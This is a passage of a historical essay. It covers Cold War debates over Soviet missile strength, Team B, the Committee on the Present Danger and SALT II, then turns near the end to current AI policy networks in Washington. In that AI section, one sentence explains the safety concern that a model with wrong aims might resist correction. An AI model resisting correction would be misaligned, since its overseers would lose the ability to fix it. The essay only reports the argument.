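Podvig's own calculation is more realistic. He used the actual mix of Soviet missiles and warhead yields, assumed that 85 per cent of missiles would work, and counted a silo as destroyed if the blast pressure reached 1,500 pounds per square inch. He also assumed that no warhead would wreck another arriving near it, which favours the attacker. With the American figures for accuracy and yield, his model reproduced the official results, so the disagreement comes from those figures, not the method. With the Soviet figures, in 1991 Moscow barely reached the ability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

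The Soviet data have limits. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, but missiles fired at the United States would have flown 8,000 or 9,000, so their accuracy in an attack would probably have been worse. Podvig also had to convert the Soviet measure, a maximum error, into a CEP by dividing it by 2.3.

His conclusion that the Soviet force was never able to destroy most of the Minuteman missiles seems too strong. The official estimate of 1981 was that a Soviet attack would have a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying each silo, so if the Soviets reached that level in 1991, they could by then have destroyed most of the missiles. Even in the illustrative table, the improved SS-18 destroys almost 700 of 1,000 silos. Minuteman was vulnerable, but far less so than either the official analysts or their critics believed.

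The difference matters because 309 surviving missiles out of 1,000 could still have attacked many military targets, whereas Nitze's scenario left the president with little choice except to strike cities. American land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads in total, so the survivors would have carried nearly 700.

American intelligence also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. It thought they could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch, and in some cases 15,000 or more. None was built to withstand more than 1,500, and about 40 per cent were built for 150 or less. Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979, some 40 per cent fewer than American intelligence thought. Advocates of the window of vulnerability compared what each side would have left after an exchange, so this error made the United States look worse off.

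### Official errors in both directions

Raymond Garthoff's history for the CIA records large overestimates of Soviet forces long before Team B existed. Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to build 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that served as tankers. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the estimators forecast that the Soviets would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when they actually had four. The estimators thought it prudent to lean towards the worst plausible case, because underestimating an enemy could lead to defeat, while overestimating one would only waste money.

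The agencies also made errors in the opposite direction in the 1950s, underestimating the number of Soviet troops early in the decade and the number of medium bombers from 1954 to 1957. Their best-known mistake of the 1960s was to expect too few intercontinental missiles, and they also underestimated future shorter-range forces. According to Team B, the agencies predicted in their 1964 estimate that the Soviet fleet of almost 900 medium bombers and tankers would shrink to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but the fleet still numbered 650 in mid-1976.

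In the 1970s the forecasts became too high again. The 1974 estimate, which PFIAB's chairman had called complacent, gave a range of 7,000 to 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. According to Podvig, the Soviets planned to reach 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and stay at that level. In 1981–82, when the planned build-up was nearly complete, American analysts still predicted about 10,000 by 1988, assuming that Moscow would ignore SALT II.

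No one forecast Soviet forces consistently better than the rest. In June 1961 the Air Force, whose later dissents Team B cited with approval, forecast that the Soviets would have up to 1,450 intercontinental missiles by mid-1966, a number they reached only in 1971. The Army and Navy had made the most accurate estimates in the missile gap debate. The most alarmed agency's forecast was far too high in 1961, but a few years later it was roughly right.

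### What former Soviet officials said

After the Cold War, John Hines and two colleagues at the BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, asked the people who had planned for nuclear war whether Soviet leaders had thought they could win one. Andrew Marshall, who had briefed Team B in 1976, sponsored the study through his Pentagon office. BDM completed it in 1995, and the National Security Archive published it in 2009.

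The researchers interviewed 22 former Soviet officers, officials, designers and analysts. They included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff; General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised a chief of the General Staff on doctrine and directed a three-volume work on strategy; and Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on the arms industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. For comparison, the researchers also interviewed seven Americans, including the former defence secretaries Harold Brown and James Schlesinger.

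The Soviet witnesses gave little support to the idea that their leaders expected to win a nuclear war. They described a 1968 Defence Ministry study that found the Soviet Union could not win one even if it struck first. In 1981 the General Staff concluded that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. Official ideology still held that the country could survive, but according to the interviews, nobody in the leadership believed it. The officers also doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long, so they had little reason to count on an American president surrendering after an attack on his silos.

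Almost all of them said they had expected the United States to strike first. They had seen in satellite photographs that American silos were lightly protected and close together, and they reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. Team B had similarly inferred an offensive plan from Soviet weapons.

Other testimony supports Team B. The Soviets had sought superiority, especially in land-based missiles, though they explained this as fear of falling behind. In the 1960s military leaders wanted to be able to pre-empt an American attack by firing once they detected preparations for it. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, opposed this, but it remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, described plans for a war in Europe, which assumed that NATO would attack first. Soviet forces would counter-attack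 and advance 500 kilometres in the first five to seven days. If they saw NATO preparing to launch nuclear weapons, they would want to fire theirs first. Batenin said the SS-20 missile made planning on this scale possible. Team B had similarly warned that the Soviets wanted nuclear superiority in Europe as well as in intercontinental forces.

Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, the doctoral thesis he based on the same interviews, finds that Soviet planners preferred to strike first for purely military reasons but were deeply pessimistic about their chances of doing so. They therefore prepared to launch when warned of incoming missiles or to retaliate after an attack. Pipes had described the military preference fairly well, but he missed the pessimism.

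An American intelligence paper of the late 1980s, which Gates forwarded to the White House in *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates*, reached a partly similar view. It said that the Soviets had rejected mutual assured destruction and sought "superior capabilities to fight and win a nuclear war", and that Soviet leaders considered such a war a catastrophe to avoid if possible. The paper is not independent support for Team B, because it is another American reading of Soviet behaviour and one of its writers, Fritz Ermarth, had briefed the panel in 1976.

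### How far to trust the testimony

The interviews have obvious weaknesses, and the researchers admitted many of them. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) explain in their introduction to the transcripts in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* that many witnesses disliked tape recorders, particularly in 1989 and 1990, when several were not yet convinced that the Cold War had ended. Some records therefore rest on notes or on the interviewer's memory. The researchers tried to question people alone, but the colleagues who had arranged a meeting sometimes sat in. The researchers also rephrased awkward questions and used provocative remarks to get answers, which may have influenced what people said.

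The witnesses had motives too, because their side had lost and officers could protect their reputations by describing their plans as defensive and blaming the arms industry for the excesses. They also contradicted each other. Akhromeev dismissed reports that Moscow had feared an American attack in the early 1980s and said nobody had considered war imminent. Batenin, who was on the General Staff at the time, could not remember a more tense period since the Cuban missile crisis.

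Documents can correct some of this. Podvig found that Soviet programmes of the 1970s worked hard on missiles that could still be fired after an attack. The new missiles could leave their silos within about three minutes of a nuclear strike on them, and the Soviets ran a series of nuclear tests to make the electronics resistant to radiation. Team B had taken the strengthened Soviet command posts as proof that the Soviets planned to fight and win. But a country that wants only to retaliate also needs its missiles and commanders to survive, so this evidence fits both theories.

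Accuracy is a better test, since a country needs it to destroy silos but not to destroy cities. Between 1978 and 1980 the Soviets tested a warhead that steered itself to its target, then shelved it for several years. Podvig argues that they would hardly have shelved it if they had wanted a first-strike force. But he also reports that better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles they deployed from 1979. The Soviets wanted better accuracy, but it was apparently not their top priority.

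These documents are not fully independent of the interviews. Most of them come from the papers of Kataev, who was one of the witnesses and helped Hines arrange and assess other interviews. The flight-test results and silo figures are still much stronger evidence than recollections, because officials recorded them for their own use during the Cold War.

According to the interviews, Brezhnev was seriously ill by the mid-1970s, and the heads of the arms industry largely decided in his place how many missiles to build. They delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested, kept old models in production and resisted cuts because factories would lose jobs. Podvig likewise finds that the Soviets chose three different missiles with MIRVs largely to satisfy rival design bureaus. Marshall was not persuaded that the industrialists had this much power, according to the National Security Archive.

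If the witnesses were right, Team B was correct that Soviet planning did not mainly respond to the United States, and that civilians had little hope of competing with the military for money. But it was wrong to think the build-up followed a deliberate plan for victory. William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, concludes that both Team B and the official analysts misunderstood Soviet thinking. Hines's finding that American actions had relatively little effect on the size of Soviet nuclear forces also weakens the arms controllers' case. The six-month pause that Paul Warnke proposed in 1975 would probably not have slowed Soviet weapons production.

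## Whether the counter-experts or events ended the arms controllers' influence

By 1981 the counter-experts seemed to have won. The Senate had never voted on SALT II, the defence budget was rising fast, and the new president belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger. Eugene Rostow, who had chaired the Committee's executive committee, now ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Paul Warnke had run four years earlier. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iran hostage crisis, in which militants held American diplomats for more than a year, would have damaged Carter and his treaty even if the Committee had never existed.

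### Signs of displacement

The claim that one group of experts displaced another can be tested against five signs: who got government jobs, who had access to officials and secrets, how much the country spent on weapons, what happened to the treaties, and whose ideas set the terms of debate. If the Committee caused the change, these signs should shift after November 1976, and other causes should not explain the shift equally well.

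The arms controllers suffered their worst losses of jobs and access before the Committee existed. Nixon disbanded the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. In *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, the physicist Frank von Hippel says he thinks Nixon did so largely because Richard Garwin, a member, had publicly opposed the administration.

The arms controllers did better under Carter, and the Committee's first months were their best in years. A January 1977 transition memorandum listed ten people for the top national security jobs, including Warnke, Cyrus Vance, Harold Brown and Paul Nitze. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, Carter nominated or appointed all of them except Nitze and the former diplomat George Ball.

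### Polls, budgets and votes

In most springs of the 1970s, the General Social Survey, a national poll run from the University of Chicago, asked Americans whether the country was spending too little on defence. The table lists its results alongside budgets and Senate votes.

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 1972 | Senate vote for Henry Jackson's demand that the next treaty set equal limits | 56–35 |
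| Spring 1973 | Americans who thought defence spending too low | 11% |
| Spring 1975 | Americans who thought defence spending too low | 17% |
| Spring 1976 | Americans who thought defence spending too low | 24% |
| November 1976 | The Committee goes public | |
| March 1977 | Senate vote for Warnke as chief negotiator | 58–40 |
| Spring 1978 | Americans who thought defence spending too low | 27% |
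| Fiscal year 1979 | Defence spending as a share of GDP | 4.5%, down from 5.4% in 1975 |
| September 1979 | Senate vote for 5 per cent real growth in defence spending in 1981 and 1982 | 55–42 |
| November 1979 | Foreign Relations Committee vote for SALT II | 9–6 |
| December 1979 | Armed Services Committee vote for a report against SALT II | 10–0, seven abstaining |
| Spring 1980 | Americans who thought defence spending too low | 56% |
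| Spring 1982 | Americans who thought defence spending too low | 29% |
| Fiscal year 1986 | Defence spending as a share of GDP | 6.0% |

The share of Americans who wanted more defence spending had more than doubled before the Committee held its first press conference, so the Committee cannot have caused that increase. South Vietnam fell in April 1975, the Soviet Union was deploying its first missiles with MIRVs, and late that year Cuban troops arrived in Angola to fight for a Soviet-backed movement. Critics such as Jackson, Albert Wohlstetter and Ronald Reagan were attacking détente at the same time, so events may not explain the whole increase.

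In the first year and a half of the campaign, the figure rose by only three points. It then doubled between the spring of 1978 and the spring of 1980. The survey did not run in 1979, so we cannot separate the effect of that summer's SALT hearings from the effects of the hostage crisis and the invasion. By 1982 the figure had fallen almost to its 1978 level, although the Committee's members were now in office and still warning of Soviet strength. Americans seem to have reacted more to news from abroad, and then to increased spending, than to arguments about throw-weight.

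The defence budget also began to rise early. In January 1976 Ford asked Congress for growth above inflation and got most of it. Carter trimmed Ford's last request and cancelled the B-1 bomber. In 1977 he promised the NATO allies that he would aim for 3 per cent real growth, but defence spending kept shrinking as a share of the economy until 1979.

The defence spending increases of autumn 1979 are much harder to explain without the treaty's critics. The Senate voted for 5 per cent growth in September, before the hostage crisis. Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia and others had made their support for SALT II conditional on higher spending, and Henry Kissinger had recommended the same condition at the hearings. On 12 December, two weeks before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in force, Carter promised five years of increases averaging more than 4.5 per cent.

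The Committee had argued for a build-up for three years, and here it probably helped to get one. But Nunn had bargaining power only because Carter needed 67 votes for a treaty. Nitze had predicted that SALT II would make Congress stop paying for new weapons, but the effort to ratify it had the opposite effect.

### Nitze's ideas in the Carter White House

Carter's officials kept the Committee's leaders out of office but spent a good deal of time on their arguments. In July 1977 Brown told Carter that the Pentagon had ended production of the Minuteman III, and pointed out in support that even "Paul Nitze's 'Committee on the Present Danger'" was looking ahead to the MX missile. In November Zbigniew Brzezinski sent the president a rebuttal of the case against SALT II, which noted that Nitze was adamant about allowing mobile missiles. *The Nitze Scenario* suggests that Carter's team tried for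 a permanent treaty partly to satisfy such critics, and that trying to replace the terms Ford had already agreed with Leonid Brezhnev was probably a mistake.

The same book credits Nitze with prompting the White House to plan for limited nuclear war, but the policy was older. In January 1974 Nixon had ordered the Pentagon, in National Security Decision Memorandum 242, to prepare nuclear options short of an all-out attack. Brzezinski and his assistant William Odom were trying to make that directive work. They concentrated on keeping the president in contact with his forces during a war, whereas Nitze cared most about the big Soviet missiles. Carter, a former naval officer, had his own questions about limited war, and Brzezinski advised him to visit Strategic Air Command headquarters for briefings.

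The demand for equal limits follows a similar pattern. Jackson persuaded the Senate to endorse it in 1972, and Ford and Brezhnev accepted it at Vladivostok in November 1974, when they agreed to limit each side to 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. By the time the Committee was founded, the Senate would not have approved a treaty with unequal limits. The critics had changed the terms of debate, but mainly through Jackson and several years before the Committee existed.

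The Committee then shifted the argument from numbers of launchers to what would survive a first strike. It succeeded in winning concessions from its opponents. McGeorge Bundy accepted that Minuteman missiles were becoming vulnerable, and Carter supported the MX missile.

### Why the Senate never voted on SALT II

Several of SALT II's troubles in 1979 came from abroad. Because of the Iranian revolution, the United States lost two listening posts that it had used to follow Soviet missile tests, which made the treaty harder to verify. At the end of August, Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and a supporter of the treaty, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. He said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade remained. The brigade turned out to have been in Cuba since the early 1960s, but the dispute delayed the treaty for weeks.

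Both episodes affected votes. Two of the six members of Church's committee who opposed the treaty in November were Democrats. John Glenn doubted that the United States could verify it without the posts in Iran, and Richard Stone of Florida had been the first senator to press the administration about the brigade. Neither needed Nitze's calculations to vote no. If both had voted yes, the treaty would have had 11 of the committee's 15 votes, slightly more than the two-thirds it required in the full Senate.

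The Armed Services Committee, where the military objections carried more weight, was much more hostile. On 20 December, a few days before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, ten of its members backed a report concluding that the treaty as it stood was not in the national security interest. SALT II was therefore already in serious trouble when the invasion began, though nobody can know how a vote would have gone after more amendments and promises of money.

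On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay debate on the treaty. He did not withdraw it, and both governments kept observing most of its limits.

Nitze thought that the invasion confirmed his warnings about Soviet risk-taking. *The Nitze Scenario* argues instead that Brezhnev feared a government friendly to Washington would take power on the Soviet border, and that he saw NATO's decision of 12 December to put new missiles in Europe as evidence that détente was dead. If so, the campaign and the invasion were not wholly separate causes. A Soviet leader who expected the Senate to reject SALT II had less to lose by sending in troops, and the Committee had done much to create that expectation. We can only guess how much the expectation influenced Moscow's decision.

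Reagan called the SALT II treaty fatally flawed when he ran for president, yet in 1982 he said he would not undercut it as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. He had practical reasons to respect the limits, since American programmes mostly fitted under them, while the Soviet Union had missile factories running and could have put more warheads on the SS-18. In 1985 he ordered the Navy to retire an old missile submarine so that a new one would not break the limit on MIRVs.

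The treaty would have expired at the end of that year. In May 1986 Reagan accused Moscow of breaking it with a new missile and said that the United States would no longer be bound by it. In November the Air Force exceeded a limit by fitting one more bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union never made the cuts of about 250 launchers that a ratified treaty would have required. So the campaign helped to deny the arms controllers a ratified treaty and those cuts, but most of the limits lasted longer than the treaty was meant to.

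### The Committee in office

Reagan's appointments are the clearest evidence that the counter-experts ended the arms controllers' influence. Thirty-three members of the Committee served in his administration, not counting Reagan himself. William Casey ran the CIA and Jeane Kirkpatrick was ambassador to the United Nations. Richard Allen was Reagan's first national security adviser, Richard Perle handled arms-control policy at the Pentagon, and nobody with Warnke's views held a comparable post.

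Reagan was able to make these appointments because he won an election that depended heavily on inflation and the hostages. The Committee had helped him by supplying facts, phrases and the support of well-known Democrats. In a speech in August 1980 he quoted Nitze's line that the men in the Kremlin "do not want the war; they want the world". But he had nearly taken the Republican nomination from Ford in 1976 by attacking détente, months before the Committee appeared, and he would surely have staffed his government with critics of SALT anyway. The Committee influenced which critics he chose, since without it a Republican president would have been less likely to give these posts to Democrats such as Nitze, Rostow and Kirkpatrick.

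Membership was also a poor guide to policy. The 33 included George Shultz, who became secretary of state in 1982 and spent much of the next six years arguing inside the administration for agreements with Moscow. Caspar Weinberger's Pentagon, where Perle worked, resisted many of them. Rostow lost his job in January 1983, after defending a compromise on missiles in Europe that Nitze had negotiated and the administration had turned down.

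### The freeze movement and the scientists

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, when Reagan won the presidency, voters in 59 of 62 towns in the west of the state approved a freeze. In 1982 freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a freeze.

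*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) attributes the movement to the Reagan administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war. The votes in Massachusetts show that the movement began earlier, but the talk helped it grow. About a million people gathered in Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982. The Committee's arguments had been more useful in opposition than in power. When officials repeated Richard Pipes's claim that Moscow planned to fight and win a nuclear war, and wanted forces to match, they made the public afraid of their own government.

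The freeze movement gave some arms controllers a new way to gain influence. Von Hippel had become chairman of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1979. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) describes how he joined the movement and worked to end nuclear tests and the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons.

The arms controllers also had influence through Moscow. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile defence based partly in space. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who had worked on powerful lasers, set up a committee of Soviet scientists that wrote to its American counterparts asking whether they still opposed missile defence. Von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the FAS director, answered that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened, and the two groups began visiting each other. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet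 space research institute, led studies that recommended Moscow rely on much cheaper countermeasures rather than copy SDI.

Velikhov became an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and that August stopped Soviet nuclear tests. Reagan did not join him, and American officials argued that nobody could verify a test ban. So in May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that private American scientists put seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov got permission over a weekend, and the Americans arrived with their equipment on 9 July. In August the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate did not agree until 1992.

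The visits also allowed Americans to check some Pentagon claims. One group went to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and judged that it was built for early warning, not for directing a missile defence. Its location did break the ABM Treaty, as Washington had said, and the Soviet government later admitted this and began to tear the radar down. In 1989 another group visited a laser site that the Pentagon had presented as part of a secret Soviet SDI. They found only weak lasers, whose operators said they could not detect a reflection even from a satellite fitted with a mirror for the purpose. Team B had described the Soviet effort on such weapons as enormous in 1976.

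Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events and have an interest in their being seen as important. Even so, the arms-control scientists of the mid-1980s had better access to the Soviet leader than to their own president, which casts doubt on the claim that they had lost their influence.

### Nitze as negotiator and the INF Treaty

Reagan put Nitze in charge of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which began in Geneva in November 1981. The United States proposed that both sides give up all their land-based missiles of this range. The Soviet Union already had hundreds of SS-20s and the Americans had not yet deployed any comparable missiles, so many arms controllers dismissed this "zero option" as designed to fail.

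In July 1982 Nitze went for a walk in the Jura mountains with the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and worked out a compromise without authority from Washington. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviets would keep SS-20s on theirs, and the Americans would give up the fast Pershing II and use only slower cruise missiles. Both governments rejected it. Nitze had spent the late 1970s denouncing a treaty that left the Soviets with an advantage in large missiles, and he was now willing to accept a Soviet monopoly in fast ones as part of a wider bargain.

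Nitze applied the arms controllers' reasoning to SDI as well. In February 1985 he said the United States should deploy a defence only if it could survive an attack and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning adding to the defence had to cost less than adding missiles to overwhelm it. Otherwise the other side would build more missiles. Jerome Wiesner and his colleagues had used much the same argument against the Safeguard system in 1969, when Nitze was lobbying for it. The administration adopted Nitze's conditions as policy, and no proposed space defence came close to meeting them.

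The Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe. After they returned in 1985, they refused for two years to agree to an INF treaty unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987, and in December he and Reagan signed the treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

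Both camps could claim credit for the INF treaty. Nitze had said in 1974 that Moscow would bargain seriously only when the balance stopped shifting in its favor, and the treaty followed an American build-up. A letter in Physics Today complained that von Hippel, in an earlier article on Gorbachev's scientific advisers, gave no credit to the Reagan and Bush administrations and did not mention that the Pershing II was a response to the SS-20. The objection is fair, because without the Pershings the Americans would have had little to trade. But the missiles had been in Europe for over three years before Gorbachev changed his position, and in that time it was mainly the leadership in Moscow that had changed. His scientists had told him that he could defeat SDI cheaply, which made it easier to stop insisting on limits on it.

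The arms controllers lost influence on treaties for about six years, counting from the shelving of SALT II to the installation of seismometers in Kazakhstan. The Committee probably made the Senate more hostile to SALT II in 1979, and it certainly supplied many of the people who took office in 1981. It did not cause the arms controllers' loss of access under Nixon or the first shift in public opinion, and it could not prevent arms control from returning under Reagan, who was himself a member.

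### Whether there was one community to displace

All of this assumes that the arms controllers were a single group with a position to lose. Emanuel Adler regarded them as a coalition of factions and doubted this assumption. In *The emergence of cooperation* he also notes that other groups took part in the debate, including campaigners for total disarmament who sometimes helped the arms controllers.

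The factions split over the freeze. Wiesner and George Kennan supported it, while Bundy, who had defended the treaty approach against Nitze, thought it dubious. William Colby endorsed it, though he had been a founding member of the Committee a few years earlier. Thomas Schelling, whose theory had united the factions, thought the trouble had started well before 1976. In a 1985 *Foreign Affairs* article, "What Went Wrong with Arms Control", he dated the end of the good years to 1972 and blamed negotiators for counting weapons without asking which ones made war more likely. Nitze had made a similar complaint about SALT.

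Benjamin Wilson, going further than Adler, told the Harvard Gazette that the leading arms controllers were "R&D elites" who represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions and always argued for more research to make better weapons. In his account, strategists were protecting retaliatory forces before they had a theory of stability, and they later used the theory flexibly to justify policies they wanted for other reasons. They also put much effort into explaining why disarmament was impossible to verify and would reward whichever country rearmed first, which Wilson notes suited the laboratories well.

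Wilson's book calls the bargain a "doctrine of development without deployment", a phrase Matias (2026) quotes in *Strange Stability*, a response to the book. Scientists could oppose building a system while the government kept paying them to study it. Publishers Weekly's review, *Strange Stability*, says more bluntly that the advisers had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race. If Wilson is right, the Committee took over from another part of the defence establishment rather than defeating a movement for restraint, and the people who wanted to abolish the weapons had lost long before.

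Wilson provoked his critics most with a January 2026 article about Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had publicly attacked missile defence in 1968 after years of secret work on it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Hans Bethe* page lists four replies, including ones by von Hippel and by Garwin's son. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) checked some of Wilson's documents. Wilson had dropped the "may" from a 1960 White House panel's statement that there "may be valid arguments" for a defence system. He had also left out a 1965 report's warning that deploying missile defences might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage".

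Bernstein's best evidence against the claim that Bethe and Garwin hid their work is a letter Garwin wrote to every senator in July 1969. Garwin opposed Safeguard in the letter and stated that he had "contributed to the development of the concepts" behind it. Bernstein also asks what proof there is that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. Neither side can settle the dispute over Bethe soon, because the government has closed his papers to researchers.

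These objections damage Wilson's account of two men's honesty and motives more than his account of the institutions. Garwin's letter clears him of concealment, but it also confirms that he both helped to design the system and led the case against it. The 1965 panel had doubts but still recommended further research. Bernstein plausibly reads that as a compromise with people who wanted to deploy at once, but Wilson can reply that the advisers usually ended up recommending research.

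Wilson's claim that the advisers always wanted better weapons is more convincing about the insiders of the 1950s and 1960s than about the scientists who kept working for arms control after Nixon had shut them out. Wiesner, who had been central to the advisory system under Eisenhower and Kennedy, supported the freeze, which would have stopped the testing and production that kept the weapons laboratories busy. Von Hippel spent years trying to end nuclear tests altogether.

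## The networks that dispute AI safety claims

The arms controllers were a coalition whose members disagreed about many things, and the people who now argue over advanced AI are also divided. As of December 2026, three loose networks compete for influence over AI policy in Washington. The AI safety network consists of researchers, organisations and funders who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want safeguards or limits. A security-minded network thinks losing the technology to China is the larger danger. The accelerationists believe faster AI development does more good than harm and oppose most restraints on it.

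In 2025 the safety network seemed to have lost. President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's AI rules, and his officials talked about winning the AI race. A year later, his administration was asking to see new models before their release, and one of its orders had led a company to switch off the company's best models.

### The AI safety network

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the network's best-known claim, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed it. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, cited cooperation against nuclear war as proof that the world can manage such a danger. Dispatches' *AI and Its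 Discontents*, an essay hostile to the industry, criticizes the same executives for continuing to build the systems they had warned about.

The reasoning behind the statement is that developers cannot be sure what aims a model has picked up, because they train it on data and reward it for good results rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model with the wrong aims and more ability than its makers might resist correction, and companies racing each other have little time to check a model's aims. Members of the network disagree about how likely the worst outcome is and what to do about it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, while others would settle for tests and published safety plans.

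Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Holly Elmore discovered it at Harvard while studying evolutionary biology. She told Dispatches that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, she left her job to start the protest group PauseAI US.

Wealthy donors have funded the network. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety through the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is another large donor. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million on paper. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, so some funders of warnings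 about AI also stand to profit from its sale.

It entered government through the Biden administration. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department then set up an AI Safety Institute and hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its safety work. Open Philanthropy's grants also helped pay for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name.

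The network did better in the states. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Both laws are mild. Dispatches points out that California lets each developer write its own safety standards and change them later, provided it acts openly and in good faith.

### The case that losing to China is worse

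Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and his deputy was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. The commission's *Final Report* (2021) warns that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners argued that AI would change the economy, intelligence and warfare together, and that China intended to lead the world in AI within a decade. They argued that whoever led would shape the technology that other countries bought, including the tools their governments used to watch citizens.

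They saw little point in restraint that only Americans would observe. For example, they opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because they expected Russia and China to sign and then ignore it. They wanted Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and they wanted American chips to stay at least two generations ahead of China's.

The commissioners took some dangers of the technology seriously. They asked the US government to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. One of them, Jason Matheny, had founded a research centre at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He later became president of RAND, so the largest funder of the safety network and the security establishment shared at least one expert.

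When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt started a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, led by the commission's former staff director, Ylli Bajraktari. Schmidt modelled it on a study that Henry Kissinger had directed for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s. The project calls the years to 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future". In November 2024 a separate body that advises Congress on China went further and recommended building AI as capable as humans through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

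The idea of a race became official policy on 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Three accompanying executive orders made it easier to build data centres, barred the government from buying what Trump called "woke" AI, and promoted exports. But the plan also told officials to test powerful models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling AI systems, which the safety network had wanted for years. The plan's signatories were Marco Rubio, as national security adviser; Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and was the accelerationists' most powerful ally. The commission had put forward the plan's central premise four years earlier, though Schmidt's project did not write the plan.

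The two networks that shared this plan soon disagreed over chip exports. In the summer of 2025 Trump let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip made for that market, and in December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Sacks defended the exports, arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise build their own suppliers. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had urged the administration not to sell. He agreed with Amodei on this question, and the two had written a newspaper article in January 2025 calling for tighter controls.

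Schmidt himself has come to doubt that the United States should simply develop AI as fast as it can. In March 2025 he, Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper advised against a Manhattan Project for AI on the grounds that China would respond. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, it argues that states which recognise the danger will deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to attack any project that moves too fast.

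The security case assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, it hardly matters which country builds it. The usual reply is that a country with a long lead can slow down and test its models without falling behind, whereas one that is level with its rival cannot. That is a good argument for wanting a lead, but a lead improves safety only if the country is willing to give up some of it to slow down and test, and the Action Plan does not describe when or how the United States would do so.

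The Committee on the Present Danger: China, which borrowed the older committee's name, seems to have had little part in this. Brian Kennedy and Frank Gaffney launched it in March 2019, and it has campaigned mainly to keep Chinese companies out of American stock markets and investment funds. Its members had no visible role in the commission, Schmidt's project or the Action Plan. Its best-known member, Steve Bannon, however, publicly opposed the accelerationists. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

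### The case for speed

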